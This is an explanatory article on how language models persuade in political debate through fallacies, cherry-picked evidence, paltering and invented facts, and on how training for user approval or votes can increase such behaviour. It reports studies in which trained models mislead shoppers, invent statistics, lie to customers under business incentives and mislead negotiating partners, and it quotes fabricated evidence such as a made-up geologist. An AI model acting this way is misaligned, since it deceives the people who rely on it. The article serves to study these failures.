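# How language models persuade with fallacies, selective evidence and invented facts in political debate

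## What counts as a fallacy, selective evidence or an invented fact

A large language model is a computer program that writes text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them political questions. If a user asks for a defence of a tax cut, the model writes one in seconds, and it will also write the opposite case if asked. Some of these arguments are good, but others use faulty reasoning, include only the evidence that supports their side, or cite studies that nobody carried out.

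An argument with any of these faults may still persuade a listener whom a careful argument would not. Whether an argument changes minds, whether its facts are true and whether its conclusion follows from them are separate questions.

### How a language model writes an argument

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The program picks one, usually from among the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers set these probabilities through pretraining, in which they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. No step in this procedure checks a claim against a source. The model can plausibly continue a sentence that begins "A 2019 study of 3,000 voters found" whether or not such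 a study exists. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a student guessing on a hard exam instead of admitting uncertainty. Many chatbots can now search the web, which adds real documents to the text so far, but the model still writes its answer the same way.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes post-training as the fine-tuning that firms do to a finished model to shape its behaviour. One common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. Post-training is largely why a text predictor can follow an instruction such as "now argue the other side". A high score means that an answer resembles answers people liked,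 which does not guarantee that it is true. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) accordingly treats reward models as imperfect proxies for truth.

### What makes an argument a fallacy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* starts from a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems to be better than it really is. A stricter definition, familiar from textbooks, is an argument that seems valid but is not, where "valid" means that the premises, if true, guarantee the conclusion. The stricter definition wrongly excludes begging the question, in which the conclusion reappears among the premises, because any statement follows validly from itself. Most good political arguments also fail its test of validity, since evidence about a minimum wage, for example, can make a conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it.

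Pragma-dialectics, a theory that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst introduced in the 1980s, treats argument as a way for two parties to settle a difference of opinion on the merits. They make the disagreement clear, agree on starting points, argue, and conclude. *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023) lists ten rules that such a discussion must follow. Neither party may stop the other from advancing or doubting a standpoint. Whoever advances a standpoint must defend it on request, and an attack must address a standpoint that the other party has actually taken. Other rules require relevance, clear language and honest treatment of what both sides have already accepted. A fallacy is any move by either party, at any stage, that breaks one of the rules.

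People who argue want both to be reasonable and to win. The theory calls balancing these aims strategic manoeuvring, and a fallacy is a manoeuvre that has "derailed" because the arguer has given up reasonableness for effectiveness. Goffredo, Haddadan and colleagues labelled fallacies in US presidential debates for *Fallacious Argument Classification in Political Debates*. They include the motive in their definition, saying that speakers break the rules "for assumed persuasive gains". The gains are only assumed because a fallacy can fail to persuade.

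The account suits language models well because it judges a move by its effect on the discussion, so nobody has to establish whether the model meant to deceive. The theorist Douglas Walton, however, at one point reserved "fallacy" for arguments that someone uses in order to deceive, and called the unintended ones blunders. He also doubted that one set of rules fits every conversation. A negotiation and an inquiry have different goals, so a threat to walk out may be fair in a negotiation but worthless in an inquiry. Van Eemeren and Garssen partly concede this point by allowing the exact standards to vary with the setting.

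People who have never read the rules mostly agree with them. In experiments that van Eemeren and Garssen report, participants rated contributions to short dialogues from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). An abusive personal attack averaged 2.91 and a legitimate one 5.29. Among two dozen types of fallacy, only the reply "you do it too" averaged above the midpoint, at 4.45. These fallacies were textbook examples, but fallacies in real debate are usually disguised. When the researchers disguised an abusive attack as criticism of someone who was posing as an expert, participants found it substantially less unreasonable.

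### Eight fallacies in political argument

The climate example in the table comes from *Whataboutisms* (Bowell, 2023), and the unemployment example adapts one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The other examples are invented.

| Fallacy | What goes wrong | Political example |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hominem | The speaker attacks the person and leaves the argument alone. | "Her housing plan is worthless. She has been divorced twice." |
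| Whataboutism | The speaker answers criticism by pointing at someone else's conduct. | "Why pick on our emissions? X-land's record is far worse." |
| Red herring | A side issue draws attention away from the question. | "You ask if this tax hurts small firms. I ask who leaked the draft." |
| Straw man | The speaker refutes a weaker position than the one the opponent holds. | "You want shorter sentences for theft, so you think stealing is fine." |
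| False cause | The speaker takes a sequence or a correlation as proof of a cause. | "Unemployment fell after we scrapped the petrol tax, so scrapping it created jobs." |
| Hasty generalization | A sweeping conclusion rests on too few cases. | "Two towns raised the minimum wage and lost jobs, so raising it always costs jobs." |
| Appeal to authority | The claim rests on a name without relevant expertise or evidence. | "A famous heart surgeon opposes the trade deal, so it must be bad." |
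| Equivocation | A key word changes its meaning partway through. | "Workers have a right to strike, and what is right cannot be wrong, so no strike is wrong." |

Most of these moves can also be legitimate, which is why the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* warns that a label cannot replace a close look at the passage and its context. Citing an expert is reasonable if the person is an expert in the field and made the claim in that capacity. Some people also defend whataboutism. Bowell discusses an essay about why New Zealand welcomed refugees from Ukraine when it had not welcomed others fleeing violence. That comparison stays on the subject because it bears directly on whether the policy is fair.

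Even published examples of fallacies can be doubtful. Goffredo and colleagues illustrate one kind of ad hominem with a remark made to Donald Trump in the 2016 debates, that a "Trump loophole" in his own proposals would benefit his business. The remark is irrelevant to whether the proposal is bad economics, but it gives voters a fair reason to ask whose interests a candidate would serve.

### Invented facts and misleading truths

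A fallacy is a flaw in how reasons support a conclusion, even though the reasons themselves may be true. An argument can also be logically flawless but start from a false claim.

Fabrication means presenting an invented fact, study, quotation or personal experience as real, whether or not anyone told the model to do so. For example, a model might give the title, sample size and result of a survey nobody ran. Getting a detail of something real wrong, such as the year of an election or reporting a survey's 52 percent as 55, is an error rather than a fabrication. Personal experience is included because a chatbot that writes "as a nurse, I saw this every week" is offering made-up eyewitness testimony.

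A model's false claim is an error if a checker finds a real survey or election that the model misreported, and a fabrication if there is none. This test is more workable for models than the one used for people, which depends on what the speaker believed, because the same guesswork can produce both errors and fabrications in a model. That guesswork recalls what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called indifference to truth.

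It is easy to get a language model to invent evidence. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had one model forge evidence for arguments meant to persuade other models to abandon correct answers. To support the false claim that silicon, not oxygen, is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust, the model cited a "Granite Analysis Project" and gave silicon's share of the crust's mass as 55.4 percent. In another sample, it quoted a Dr. Helena Richter, supposedly chair of an "International Geological Union". This quotation is both a fabrication and a fallacy. Citing a real geologist's published findings could be a respectable argument, but this appeal fails because the geologist does not exist.

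Selective evidence is harder to catch because every sentence may pass a fact check. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it as the fallacy of suppressed evidence or cherry-picking, in which the arguer leaves out relevant information, usually because it counts against the conclusion. In its example, a speaker praises the company's new computer for arriving quickly and costing well under budget, but doesn't mention buying it from a brother-in-law at 30 percent above the price elsewhere. An omission alone is not a fault, since no advocate can mention everything, but it misleads when the missing fact would change how a listener interprets the facts given.

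*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to convey a mistaken impression. It differs from an ordinary lie because every statement is true, and from a lie of omission because the speaker does more than stay silent. *Deceiving with the truth* (Harvard Gazette, 2014) gives the example of Bill Clinton, who was US president when the interviewer Jim Lehrer asked him to confirm that he had had no sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky. Clinton replied, "There is not a sexual relationship." This was true because the relationship had ended by then, but a listener who missed the present tense heard a denial that it had ever existed.

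### Taking a side honestly

Persuasion, as Simon uses the word, changes people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation skips that process and deceives them. Citing an invented study is manipulation, even though the study looks like a reason, because it gives listeners no real evidence to weigh. Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, is also manipulation. Fallacies are harder to classify. An alert reader can reject a generalization from two towns without outside help, but a straw man works best on readers who do not know the opponent's actual position. The distinction between persuasion and manipulation depends on method, so a manipulative message may well change fewer minds than an honest one.

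A model can take a side and still persuade honestly. A contested position is a political or social stance on which informed people disagree, rather than a claim that is plainly true or false. Shen and colleagues left questions about contested positions out of their test because a model that changes its answer to "Should the School Day Be Longer?" has not moved from right to wrong. People can agree on every fact about school hours and still weigh family time against exam results differently.

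The rules of reasonable discussion require someone to take a side, since a standpoint that nobody defends cannot face criticism. Taking a middle position can also be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fallacy called bothsiderism, the inference that because two arguments conflict, the truth must lie somewhere between them. So a model has not failed just because it argues one side on request. But the factual claims in its argument are still true or false, even when the question under debate is a matter of opinion.

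### A worked example: lowering the voting age

Take an imaginary country, Velmark, with imaginary figures. Two of its regions have tried letting people vote at 16. In the East, 62 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds voted, against 48 percent of people aged 18 to 24. In the West the figures were 35 percent against 47. Velmarkers who work at 16 pay income tax. The main objection to lowering the age nationally is that teenagers who live at home would copy their parents' votes. A user asks a model for a case in favour, and the model writes:

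> Velmark should let people vote at 16. When the East tried it, 62 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds voted, compared with 48 percent of those aged 18 to 24. A 2022 study by the Velmark Youth Institute followed 4,000 teenagers and found that 16-year-olds understand party programmes as well as adults do. The politicians who object are afraid of losing their seats, so their objections deserve no answer.

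The turnout sentence misleads by using true evidence selectively, which is called paltering. Both numbers are right, and a checker who looks them up will mark the claim as true. But the passage leaves out the West, where the result went the other way, so a reader will think the trials favoured the reform when the results were mixed.

The study is a fabrication. Velmark has no Youth Institute, and nobody followed 4,000 teenagers. It would still be a fabrication even if 16-year-olds understood party programmes as well as adults, because the research never happened.

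The last sentence is an ad hominem. The politicians may fear for their seats, but that doesn't weaken the worry about parents' influence, which the argument doesn't address. The sentence also breaks the first rule of pragma-dialectics, because it is an attempt to shut the objectors out of the discussion.

An honest case for the same side is available:

> Velmark should let people vote at 16. People here can take a job and pay income tax on their wages at that age, and people should have a say in choosing the government that taxes them. The regional trials do not settle the matter, because turnout among 16- and 17-year-olds was higher than among people aged 18 to 24 in the East but lower in the West. Some teenagers at home will copy their parents' votes, as opponents worry, but Velmark does not take the vote away from adults who follow a spouse or a trade union, and it should apply the same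 standard at 16.

This version is just as one-sided in its conclusion. It drops the impressive study and the flattering half of the turnout figures, so it may persuade fewer people. Its reply about spouses and unions is a legitimate "what about" argument because it applies one standard to two similar cases. It also states its principle openly enough for an opponent to challenge it. If paying tax earns a vote, then foreign residents who pay tax in Velmark should have one too, and a reader who finds that unacceptable has a good reason to doubt the principle.

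## Why training can reward arguments that disregard the truth

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. Liars keep track of the truth so they can lead their listeners away from it, while bullshitters want to make an impression and don't care whether what they say is true. The first argument for lowering Velmark's voting age fits his description of bullshit. It includes both a correct turnout figure and an invented study because they help the case.

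Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, apply the concept of bullshit to language models. Others had already disputed how well it fits. Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu held that a model has no beliefs in any meaningful sense, so they defined its bullshit by what its designers intended. Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguished "soft" bullshit, produced with indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also misleads the audience about the speaker's aims. Liang and colleagues avoid the question of a model's inner life by using the probability it gives a statement as a substitute for its belief, and the outcome its answers favour as a substitute for its intent. A program that continues text without checking it arguably produces soft bullshit from the start, but Liang and colleagues asked whether training for user satisfaction makes models more likely to tell users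 things that conflict with their own estimates of the truth.

### The Bullshit Index

The Bullshit Index compares what a model tells users with what it answers when researchers question it separately. For each statement, the researchers ask the model whether the statement is true and record the probability it gives to "yes". This is the belief, p. The claim, y, is 1 if the model told the user that the statement is true and 0 if it said the statement is false. The index is

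BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(q(1 − q))

Here r is the point-biserial correlation between p and y, which is the ordinary correlation when one variable can only be 0 or 1. M₁ is the average belief in the statements that the model claimed were true, and M₀ is the average for those it claimed were false. The standard deviation of all the beliefs is s, and q is the share of statements that the model claimed were true.

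Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, which makes s about 0.316.

| What the model claims | M₁ | M₀ | r | BI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true, false, false | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| true, false, false, true | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| false, false, true, true | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.5 | none | undefined | undefined |

The model in the first row reports its beliefs, and the model in the second ignores them. The model in the third row lies consistently. It scores as low as the honest model because lying also depends on the truth, and the two differ only in the sign of r.

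The last row is a problem for political arguments because a model arguing an assigned side may assert every factual claim it makes, leaving no M₀ to compare with M₁. The index also does not measure accuracy, since a model that sincerely repeats a mistaken belief gets a low score.

High scores also need careful interpretation. Liang and colleagues report 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o in scenarios where the assistant knew of a flaw in a product, and they treat disclosing the flaw as the claim. But the index is based on the correlation between a model's beliefs and its claims, which is only informative if the beliefs vary, and a competent model should be confident about the flaw every time. Its score could then be close to 1 even if it disclosed most of the flaws. The index is more informative when researchers compare the same model before and after training, on a mix of true and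 false statements.

### How ratings can favour false claims

In RLHF, a rater who notices a false claim can mark it down. *The Polite Liar*, a 2025 philosophical paper that makes the strongest claim about training, therefore goes too far in describing RLHF as "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". This would mean that making an answer truer does nothing for its score.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a more exact condition. They study sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user already believes, but part of their mathematics applies to any trait of an answer. In an idealized version of RLHF, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

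(probability before training) × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. A trait becomes more common exactly when the answers that have it also have the higher average value of e^(β × reward).

Suppose a model cites an invented study in 20 percent of its political arguments. If raters never look the studies up, and the reward model scores those arguments one point higher than the rest, training raises the share to 40 percent with β = 1 and 65 percent with β = 2. If raters do check, and the arguments score one point lower, the share falls to 8 percent with β = 1. The result also depends on how often the model invented studies before training. If it did so in only 1 percent of its arguments, the same one-point bonus would raise the share to just under 3 percent with β = 1. Consistent with this, Shapira and colleagues find that training hardly amplifies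 sycophancy in a model already confident of the right answer.

On this account, the problem starts with raters' preferences, and training amplifies it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, in which human raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

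Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that the timing of ratings makes this problem worse. Raters usually score a conversation as soon as it ends, when they can only judge it by how they expect things to turn out. The model has just shaped that expectation, so it can earn a high score by making people optimistic, whether or not they have reason to be.

### Training a shopping assistant to please

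The same group tested this with a simulated shop. An assistant could see the features of three products, while the customer saw only the prices and had to ask about the rest. The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on about 10,000 comparisons between conversations. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, made these comparisons instead of humans, playing the customer and picking which conversation gave better service.

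*Machine Bullshit* then varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. The product's record listed the feature the customer wanted as present, absent or unspecified. A model judge (a language model that labels another model's output) recorded what the assistant claimed in each answer.

When the truth was unknown, Llama-3-8B wrongly claimed or implied that the product had the feature in 20.9 percent of cases before training and 84.5 percent after. When the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. The older Llama-2-7B changed similarly, from 22.3 to 79.1 percent when the truth was unknown and from 18.8 to 70.9 percent when the product lacked the feature.

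In one scenario, a customer insisted on a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Two of the three machines had one, and the filter type was missing from the record for the third, which was the cheapest. The untrained model named the two machines with the filter. The trained model recommended the cheapest as an option that "may meet your requirement" and did not mention the missing information. Liang and colleagues classify this answer as paltering because it is misleading even though each word of that phrase is defensible.

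The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95 percent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). When the researchers asked the trained model about the products separately, its beliefs had not become as inaccurate as its claims. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. Their description of the trained model as "largely indifferent" is a little strong, because the model still claimed the feature more often when the product had it (97.8 percent) than when the product lacked it (67.9 percent).

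Paltering also did more harm after training. Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by whether the product met the customer's requirement and how much the customer overpaid, with a maximum score of 1. Paltering in an answer lowered this score by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 after. An unverified claim lowered it by only 0.53 after training.

A test with 200 people in *RLHS* suggests that the problem also occurs with real customers, who might be harder to fool than simulated ones. Participants who shopped with the conventionally trained Llama-3-8B rated it 3.74 out of 5 straight after the conversation. Once they learned whether the product met their requirement, their rating fell to 2.65, and the regret rate was 64 percent. The researchers also trained a second version on ratings that the simulated customer gave only after learning how the purchase turned out. People rated that version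 3.69 at first and 3.71 afterwards, and the regret rate was 23 percent. The two versions differed mainly in when the training ratings came, so this is good evidence for the explanation based on timing. The result is worrying for politics, because a voter who accepts an invented study may never learn that it was invented.

### Vague wording on political questions

Liang and colleagues also gave Llama-3-8B political prompts before and after its training in the shop, where it sold vacuum cleaners. The judge checked its answers for paltering, unverified claims, empty rhetoric (fluent language with no substance) and weasel words (vague qualifiers such as "many experts say"). All four became more frequent, so the habits the model learned in the shop did spread to politics, but the increases were much smaller than in the shop. Weasel words rose by about 9.8 percent and empty rhetoric by 6.1 percent.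 Paltering rose by 4.1 percent, compared with 57.8 percent in the shop.

The researchers then tested five larger models as their developers had released them, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Weasel words were the most common of the four kinds in political answers, appearing in 36 percent of Claude's answers to questions of political opinion and 83 percent of GPT-4o-mini's.

These figures are weak evidence of disregard for truth. The judge's instructions list "some", "many", "might" and "could" as signs of weasel words, yet "some economists expect job losses" may be the most accurate way to describe a contested position. Human labellers also agree poorly on what counts as a weasel word. And because the five models were not compared with their versions from before post-training, it is unclear how much of the vagueness post-training caused.

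When prompts opened with a left-leaning or right-leaning viewpoint, Llama-3.3-70B's rate of paltering, or misleading with selected true statements, rose from 0 to 19 percent, and its rate of empty rhetoric rose from 4 to 36 percent. These increases came from the change in prompt alone, without any further training.

### Competing for simulated votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models directly on a political goal. They used biographies of real candidates for the US Congress, 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for testing. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote pairs of one-paragraph campaign statements from each biography. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the biography while making it as compelling as possible. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 voters with different personas, who read both statements, gave their reasons and voted.

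El and Zou fine-tuned each model on the statements that most voters chose. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the voters' reasons. Each fine-tuned model then competed for votes against its original version.

The paper's summary reports that a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric, but the first two figures come from different models. Llama gained 4.9 percentage points after training with text feedback, and its disinformation rose by 26.2 percent. Qwen's disinformation rose by 22.3 percent after the simpler training, and it gained only 2.4 points.

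The rise is also relative to a low starting rate. Qwen's rate went from 5.70 to 6.97 percent, or from about 58 to 71 of 1,024 statements. A difference of 13 statements could easily be due to chance, although the rate rose for both models under both kinds of training.

A model judge labeled a statement as disinformation if it contained numbers that were not in the biography. An invented count of jobs created would qualify, but so would the correct national unemployment rate. The measure therefore includes some accurate additions and misses invented facts that contain no number.

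The result also depends on who votes. The first set of voters had short biographies, and the published examples are film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city.

| Model and training | Vote gain, voters with biographies | Change in disinformation | Vote gain, voters with demographic profiles | Change in disinformation |
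|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, simple | +2.4 points | +22.3% | +4.0 points | −12.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +3.0 points | +26.8% | +4.9 points | +7.9% |
| Llama, simple | +4.2 points | +26.2% | +5.5 points | +2.0% |
| Llama, text feedback | +4.9 points | +26.2% | +7.1 points | +2.0% |

With the second set of voters, the models won more votes than before, and the average change in disinformation was zero. Whether competition for votes leads models to invent numbers therefore depends on whether the voters reward them.

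Populist language rose with both audiences, by 9.8 percent on average with the first and 19.3 percent with the second. Before training, one model called its candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, it described the candidate as running against "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". This is the more robust finding, but it concerns style. A slogan such as "take back our country" may be divisive without being false or fallacious.

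El and Zou used real people to test only the sales pitches, which came from a parallel experiment. These people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou acknowledge that real voters know things that are not in the prompt and might punish a made-up figure. Reward models trained to persuade real people are a more direct test of how political persuasion affects accuracy.

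### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have directly replicated either experiment on newer models. Several studies from 2026 test parts of the reasoning, but their results differ on how general the problem is.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) put 18 models in the role of a customer service agent. The researchers first checked that a model knew what a customer was entitled to, such as a refund to a credit card. They then gave it a business reason to refuse, without telling it to lie. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 made no false claims in the scored conversations, and Claude Opus 4.8 made almost none. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made false claims in 52 to 54 percent of conversations, depending on how trusting the simulated customer was. Without the business incentive, no reported rate exceeded 2.1 percent. An incentive can therefore lead a model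 to misstate what it knows, but some developers have produced models that resist.

The same researchers also tried to train Llama-3.1-8B to be dishonest by rewarding outcomes that favoured the company. The model lied in 51 percent of conversations before training and in 50 to 53 percent afterwards, depending on the method. Rewarding outcomes that favoured the customer cut the rate to 40 percent with one method. These results count against the idea that any reward for winning makes a model lie more. The test was limited, however, because only 10 percent of conversations before training ended the way the company wanted, so the model had few successes to learn from.

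Training for profit had a clearer effect in haggling. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of models negotiate over groceries, each with a private limit on the price it would accept. They trained Qwen3-8B and rewarded it only for how good a deal it got. Its honesty, scored from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest), fell by 0.35 when they trained it as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. With one training method, the average price ended up above what the item was worth to the buyer.

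Dishonesty does not always help a model win, and when it doesn't, a reward for winning does not encourage it. Before any training, the models that knew the other side's limit misled their opponents but still got the worse deal. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents built on GPT-5 bid more deceptively when the rules allowed it, but did not win more often.

GPT-5.5 told no lies about refunds in one study, but in another it scored only 1.13 to 1.26 for honesty when it negotiated with an information advantage. A score of 1 means misleading but technically true, which is close to paltering. The two studies used different judges and scales, and people expect some bluffing in a negotiation. Still, a test that counts only false claims can miss a model that misleads with true ones. A model arguing one side of a political question can also mislead this way, by choosing which true facts to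 mention.

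## How the facts in a long conversation are checked

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for positions on British political issues. The models made 466,769 fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Checking them all by hand would take one person about 39,000 hours, or roughly twenty years of full-time work. This estimate is based on *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), in which two postgraduate students took around 10 hours to check just over 120 claims from AI answers about academic research. Researchers therefore leave most of the checking to other language models and ask professional fact-checkers to test a sample.

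### From a transcript to a score

The first step is to split the transcript into claims. Hackenburg's team gave GPT-4o each message that a persuading model had written and asked it to list the fact-checkable claims. They told it to skip common knowledge, to keep any country, date or source in a claim, and to word each claim so that a checker could understand it on its own.

The first argument for lowering Velmark's voting age would yield about four claims: the two turnout figures from the East, the existence of the study of 4,000 teenagers, and the study's supposed finding. If another reader counted the two turnout figures as one comparison, there would be three claims, and the invented share would rise from a half to two thirds without any change in the text.

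The second step is to discard opinion and hedging. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which models argued for or against conspiracy theories, and filtered claims more strictly than Hackenburg's team did. Their extraction model skipped opinions, advice and rhetoric, and a classifier sorted the remaining claims into six categories. They kept only specific claims that evidence could settle, and dropped vague generalities, inferences, remarks about what can be known, political value judgements and truisms. The average conversation contained about 35 claims, of which 12 or 13 were concrete and relevant enough to analyse.

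Costello's team also labelled each claim by the side it supported, and their main accuracy figures cover only claims for the side the model had to argue. Otherwise a model told to promote a conspiracy theory could look more accurate by mentioning a few true facts against it.

In the third step, a model searches the web for evidence on each claim and rates the claim's accuracy from 0 (false) to 100 (true). Hackenburg's team used a version of GPT-4o that can search the web, and told it to cite sources and explain each rating briefly. Costello's team used Sonar Pro, a model from the AI search company Perplexity. In both studies, the rating is the model's overall judgement and isn't calculated with a formula.

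The last step is to combine the ratings. Hackenburg's team calculated the share of accurate claims in each conversation and then averaged these shares for each model, leaving out conversations with no claims. This gives a conversation with few claims as much weight as one with many. Suppose one conversation has 2 claims, both true, and another has 20 claims, half of them false. The average false share is 25 percent, but 10 of the 22 claims, or 45 percent, are false. The choice between averaging conversations and counting all claims together matters for persuasion research because the conversations with the most claims may also be the least accurate.

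In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had a Perplexity model rate whole passages instead. This keeps the context, but a single score can mix truth with completeness and tone. In their experiment on the 2024 US presidential election, a passage on Donald Trump's trustworthiness scored 90, and the model's explanation faulted it for not specifying the nature of his conviction. Another passage attacking a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains scored 95, even though the explanation called it biased.

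### Where to draw the line

To report a share of false claims, researchers must decide which ratings count as false. Hackenburg's team counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, while Costello's team counted a claim as false only if it scored below 40.

Suppose a model makes ten claims and the checker rates them 95, 90, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60, 50, 45 and 20. By the first rule, three of the ten are inaccurate. By the second, only one is false. The two rules differ on the claims rated 50 and 45, and ratings in that range often go to statements that are partly right, such as a real survey result with the wrong year. The average rating is 68.5, but ten claims all rated close to 70 could have the same average.

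The figure of 19 percent inaccurate claims in Hackenburg's study therefore cannot be compared with a percentage of false claims from Costello's. Comparisons within one study are safer. When Hackenburg's team repeated their accuracy comparisons using average ratings instead of the cut-off at 50, the results were substantively the same.

### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Hackenburg's team hired two professional fact-checkers to count and rate the claims in 198 messages. Lin's team had Sonar Pro rate an existing set of 207 news articles that three professionals had rated. The table gives correlations, where 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated.

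| Task | Material | Model with the professionals' average | Professionals with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting claims (GPT-4o) | 198 chatbot messages | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Rating accuracy (GPT-4o with search) | 198 chatbot messages | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Rating accuracy (Sonar Pro) | 207 news articles | 0.79 | 0.62 |

The models were compared with the average ratings of two or three professionals, which are less noisy than one person's ratings and so easier to match. This partly explains why the models seem to agree with professionals better than professionals agree with each other. Lin and colleagues also compared Sonar Pro with each professional separately, and the average correlation fell to 0.69. That is still slightly above the correlation of 0.62 between professionals, so the model did about as well as another professional would have.

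The counts need validation as much as the ratings do, because they are used to measure each conversation's information density, which is the number of fact-checkable claims the model makes. One professional's counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.93 and the other's at only 0.69, so even trained people disagree about how many claims a message contains.

A high correlation can also hide a consistent error. If a checker rated every claim 15 points too low, the correlation would not change, but a claim that deserved 60 would get 45 and count as inaccurate. The choice of messages probably also raised the correlation. Hackenburg and colleagues selected them to spread their accuracy evenly from 0 to 100, and messages that differ widely are easier to rank than the mostly accurate ones in ordinary conversations. All 198 came from one version of GPT-4o, so the test does not show how well the checker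 rates messages from the other 18 models.

Lin's team also tested whether Sonar Pro could separate articles that most of the professionals called true from the rest. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that Sonar Pro rates a randomly chosen true article higher than a randomly chosen article from the other group. It was 0.91 overall and 0.97 for the 114 articles on which the professionals were unanimous. It was only 0.79 for the 93 on which they were not, and political arguments often contain claims that are similarly hard to judge.

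This evidence applies only indirectly to chatbot conversations. A news article has a publisher and a date, and other outlets may have covered the same story, while a chatbot's claim may be one sentence about an obscure report. The election experiment also used a different Perplexity model, Sonar Huge, for its ratings. Costello and colleagues used Sonar Pro but relied on Lin's validation, which used news articles, to support their claim ratings.

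### What a checker's mistakes do to the result

Suppose a conversation contains 25 claims, 5 of them false, and the checker catches 85 percent of false claims but wrongly flags 10 percent of true ones. On average, it flags 4.25 false claims and 2 true ones, so about a third of its flags are wrong. Counting its flags would also put the share of false claims at 25 percent instead of the actual 20 percent.

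| Assumed case | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Measured false share (real share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 25 false, checker catches 85% | 4.25 | 2 | 32% | 25% (20%) |
| 5 of 25 false, checker catches 60% | 3 | 2 | 40% | 20% (20%) |
| 1 of 25 false, checker catches 85% | 0.85 | 2.4 | 74% | 13% (4%) |

In the second row, the measured share is exactly right because two missed errors cancel out two false alarms, so a correct total does not mean that the individual verdicts are correct. The third row matters for accurate models, since most of their flags may be false alarms.

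Errors of this kind also shrink the measured differences between models. With the rates in the first row, a model whose claims are 40 percent false would be measured at 40 percent, and one whose claims are 20 percent false would be measured at 25 percent, so a gap of 20 percentage points would look like 15. If the checker makes mistakes at the same rate for both models, a reported difference is more likely to be too small than to appear where no real difference exists.

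That condition may not hold. In one prompt, Hackenburg's team told models to focus on information that the user was unlikely to know. Obscure facts are harder to find online, so a checker might wrongly reject more true claims under this prompt than under the others. Those errors could account for some of the measured drop in accuracy under this prompt.

An 85 percent catch rate is also optimistic for several published checkers. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared systems on long AI answers in which each claim had a reference label of "supported" or "unsupported". The basic method dates from FActScore (2023), which split a text into small facts and measured how many a trusted source supported. SAFE added web searches in 2024. The table gives results on FaStFact-Bench, a human-labelled test set. Macro-F1 summarizes how well a checker identifies both supported and unsupported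 claims, with 100 as a perfect score.

| Checker | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims that it passed | Searches per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (2024) | 62.1 | 65.6% | 107 |
| FIRE (2025) | 69.3 | 48.1% | 38 |
| VeriFastScore (2025) | 65.0 | 36.3% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 72.2 | 42.1% | 0 |
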